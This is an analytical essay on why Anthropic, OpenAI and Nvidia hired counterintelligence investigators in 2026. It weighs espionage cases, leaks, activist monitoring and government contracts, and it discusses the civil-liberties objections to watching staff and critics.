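Reuters published its counts on November 12. For each event, the table below shows how much of the period from January 1 to November 12 was left, and how many of the three companies' 71 hires would have come after the event if hiring had been steady.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Share of the period remaining | Hires after the event, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jury convicts a former Google engineer of economic espionage | January 29 | 91% | 64 |
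| A presidential memorandum offers AI companies help against spies | June 5 | 51% | 36 |
| The FBI arrests Alfozan | October 9 | 11% | 8 |
| The allegations about Alice Huang are in the news | October 29 | 4% | 3 |

The last date comes from Esposito (2026), *Trump’s Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*, one of the first articles about the affair.

Even 8 and 3 are probably too high as estimates of the hires the two cases could have caused. Recruiting an experienced investigator usually takes months, because the company has to advertise the job, then interview and check candidates, and the person it chooses has to give notice elsewhere. Most people who joined in late October must have applied in the summer. These late hires are also the most likely to be missing from the counts, and if Revelio's data ends on September 30, the two cases can't have caused any of the hires in it.

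The companies could have known about the cases before the public did, but there is little sign that Nvidia did. According to ABC News, President Trump heard about the affair from US intelligence in the autumn of 2025. Officials never gave Jensen Huang a "defensive briefing", the usual warning to someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting, and he testified that he first learned of the suspicion from the New York Times. OpenAI may have suspected Alfozan before October, but it probably did not hire 22 people because of one engineer.

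The cases therefore explain Reuters' coverage of the hiring much better than the hiring itself. They may well affect later hiring counts. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had created new positions to oversee compliance and national security, and other companies are probably reviewing their own staffing.

### Earlier cases and warnings

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, fits the timing better. The Justice Department charged him in March 2024 with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, published that month, says one Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets on January 29, 2026. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure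 to benefit China. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

AI companies therefore had a clear example of the danger from early 2024. Anthropic's nine hires that year may partly be a response to it, though some could have come before the charges. The company had also already promised the White House in July 2023 that it would invest in protection against insider threats.

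Security specialists told Axios at the time that the younger AI companies were far behind. Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years, but John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said some smaller companies "just haven't thought about it at all". Some of the hiring since then is probably an effort to catch up, which is consistent with Anthropic and OpenAI having higher rates per employee than Nvidia.

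Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, gave Axios another reason AI developers might need more protection than chip designers. A thief can use stolen AI code almost at once, but would still need the means to make chips from stolen designs. The argument applies even more strongly to model weights.

Attackers also use AI companies' names to deceive people outside those companies. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on October 1, described campaigns that the security firm Proofpoint had found. The hackers approached American policy researchers while posing as other people, including an Anthropic employee, and then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. The targets worked elsewhere, so Anthropic's own systems might never have raised an alert. Dealing with such attacks is threat-intelligence work and depends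 on contacts with other organisations. Like the arrest at OpenAI, the report came too late to explain much of the year's hiring.

### The New York Times investigation

The New York Times investigation of December 2 provides some of the best evidence that companies were worried about spies before October. According to IANS, it found that technology companies were "quietly grappling" with espionage before the Nvidia affair became public. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advised their staff on avoiding spies, such as by staying away from strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. IANS doesn't give the months, and some of the advice could date from after the arrest at OpenAI.

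The investigation also describes an approach to one of Google's AI engineers earlier in the year. A woman started talking to him at a gym in New York and said she came from a small Californian town near where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious, reported her to Google's security team, and later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

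One member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had almost doubled in a year. Google gave its staff advice about honey traps in the same year. Employees who have just been warned will report more encounters with strangers as suspicious, so reports could double without any increase in spying.

An official count for a related group of organisations rose much less. The US agency that oversees security at defence contractors identified about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology, up about 7% from just over 2,700 the year before. Reports of suspicious contacts fell over the same period from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of real approaches. The figures cover contractors and universities cleared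 to handle secrets, and few AI developers are likely to be among them.

The government's efforts may also have influenced the hiring, but it is hard to say whether they increased or reduced it. The Trump administration disbanded a strike force against technology theft that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Companies that expected less help from prosecutors had more reason to hire their own investigators. But the presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology, including by vetting staff, and the Justice Department announced a new task force on November 5. A company offered this help could hire fewer people, or hire someone to work with the agencies.

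### Protests, leaks and government contracts

Companies have reasons besides foreign spies to hire people with these skills. Anthropic also watches activists who oppose rapid AI development, according to Boguslaw's (2026) article in the magazine The American Prospect, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. The company's staff follow protests near its sites and activists near its executives, and try to predict incidents.

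Anthropic and OpenAI have both advertised for "protective intelligence" analysts. A loose definition of counterintelligence could include these jobs, and hiring prompted by protests would then look like more concern about spies.

Physical threats and espionage can also overlap. Constantin cites the case of a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis software company, as one of those that drew Silicon Valley's attention to spying by states. When someone first follows an employee home, a security team can't know whether the person is an angry critic, a criminal or an agent.

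Leaks are another likely reason, since at most companies employees who talk too freely must be far more common than foreign agents. Companies investigate an employee who sends a product plan to a journalist in much the same way as a suspected spy, by checking logs, interviewing people and searching for unusual contacts. Both companies mention leaks in their advertisements for investigators, but there is no public information on how much time the investigators spend on them.

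Government contracts could affect the counts in two ways. A company may hire former intelligence officers to win contracts, as Intelligence Online argues, and Revelio might mistake them for counterintelligence staff. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic has been recruiting for "national security sales", months after a dispute with the Defense Department over the company's refusal to let the military use its tools for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company that wants classified work also needs real security staff, because US rules require contractors that handle classified information to run an insider-threat programme. Those hires would belong in the count, even if the company was no more concerned about spying than before.

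Intelligence Online published its article only on November 18. If the worries about share prices it describes are recent, they can't explain most of the year's hires either, but the companies' interest in government contracts is older.

The published figures don't show how many of the 71 hires each motive explains. Anthropic's overall growth could explain most of the rise in its hiring. Of the other reasons, catching up with older companies after the Ding case seems the most plausible, because it fits both the dates and the low rate at Nvidia.

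### Objections to watching staff and critics

Boguslaw's article is mainly critical. It describes Anthropic's attempts to predict incidents as a "pre-crime" approach, which in some cases means reporting people to the police before they have committed any crime. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The evidence comes from job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials at Anthropic, so it is fairly strong on what the company intends to do. However, "surveillance" in the headline covers very different activities. Most people would expect a company to call the police about someone who had threatened to attack its office. Keeping records on people who have only organised a lawful protest is much more objectionable, because they may never learn about the records and have no way to correct them.

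Employees also have reasons to object, because software that flags unusual downloads and contacts can't distinguish a spy from a whistleblower. A researcher who believes a model is dangerous and wants to inform a regulator may copy documents, work odd hours and write to outsiders, all of which an insider-risk team looks for. American laws protect some disclosures to the authorities, but they don't generally prevent a company from examining the logs on its own computers. Employees who know this may keep quiet even when the law would protect them.

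According to the New York Times investigation, some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, since they might be easy targets for honey traps. This would deny those employees professional opportunities because of their sex and marital status, and California law forbids employers to discriminate on either ground. The precaution wouldn't have helped in the Nvidia case, where the target was a married chief executive.

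Axios lists employees under pressure from authoritarian home countries among the insider threats that AI companies face. The danger is real, but a team looking for it will tend to watch staff from those countries more closely than others, even though nearly all of them will be innocent. The team may also miss other threats, such as an American employee who needs money.

### Whether such hiring reduces theft

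The known cases give only weak evidence on whether counterintelligence staff prevent theft. Google had invested in counter-espionage for years, and Ding still took more than 2,000 pages. At OpenAI, Alfozan had allegedly recorded dozens of conversations by the end of September, and the company had probably made most of its 22 hires for the year by then. But the FBI arrested him just four days after cameras filmed him, before he could fly to Riyadh. The Google engineer at the gym is a more encouraging example, because he noticed something odd and knew whom to tell.

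Successful prevention rarely becomes public, so these cases can't show how often it happens. The number of thieves a company catches isn't a good measure either. Suppose that employees steal from a company eight times a year, and it detects a quarter of the thefts. It will know of two. If new investigators halve the number of thefts to four and detect half of them, the company will still know of two, although it is much safer. (These numbers are invented.)

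A better test would use staged thefts. A company could ask trusted employees to copy harmless marked files, or hire outsiders to befriend its engineers at conferences, and record how many attempts its security team noticed and how quickly. It could repeat the exercise after the team had grown to see whether the new staff made a difference. This still wouldn't measure how many thefts the team deterred.

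The specialists whom Axios interviewed in 2024 doubted that any company could stop all insider theft. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, said that short of filming employees constantly or checking them whenever they leave the building, "that stuff is hard to catch". Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, said that attackers were succeeding even against organisations that took the problem seriously. Carlin recommended starting with a cheap measure, listing the company's confidential data and who has access to it. This could well prevent more theft than hiring another investigator if the company then restricts who can open those files.

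Even so, a company doesn't need much evidence to justify the expense. At salaries of $200,000 to $500,000, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost $6.6 million to $16.5 million a year, plus shares and other costs. If the theft of a leading model would cost the company $1 billion (an invented figure), the salaries would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of such a theft by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. Nobody could measure such a small change, so hiring these people could be reasonable even if Anthropic never learned whether they had prevented a theft.

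### The limits of a security team at Nvidia

More investigators might not have made a difference in the [Company] case. [Executive] told the Senate that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board or the company, and that until recently the board hadn't asked him about them directly. If his testimony is accurate, nobody at [Company] warned him about [Associate]. The company's security staff may not have known about the relationship, or may have known and said nothing.

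A warning might not have been enough, because security staff work for the chief executive and can't order him to stop seeing someone. Only the board has authority over him, and it can't act on a relationship it doesn't know about. Senator Pete Ricketts has called for the committee to subpoena board members about what they knew of his relationships.

The board didn't learn of the affair through official vetting either. Jensen Huang has a US security clearance, and holders must normally report certain contacts with foreigners. He testified that he didn't recall filling in the forms himself, and that his lawyer had recently told him they were in order.

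Nvidia could deal with Megaspeed more easily than with its chief executive, because refusing a customer is an ordinary business decision that compliance staff can recommend without asking about anybody's private life. Gallego said at the hearing that Nvidia had eventually put Megaspeed on a list of companies it wouldn't sell to. Jensen Huang didn't dispute this, but denied that Megaspeed's ownership was the reason.
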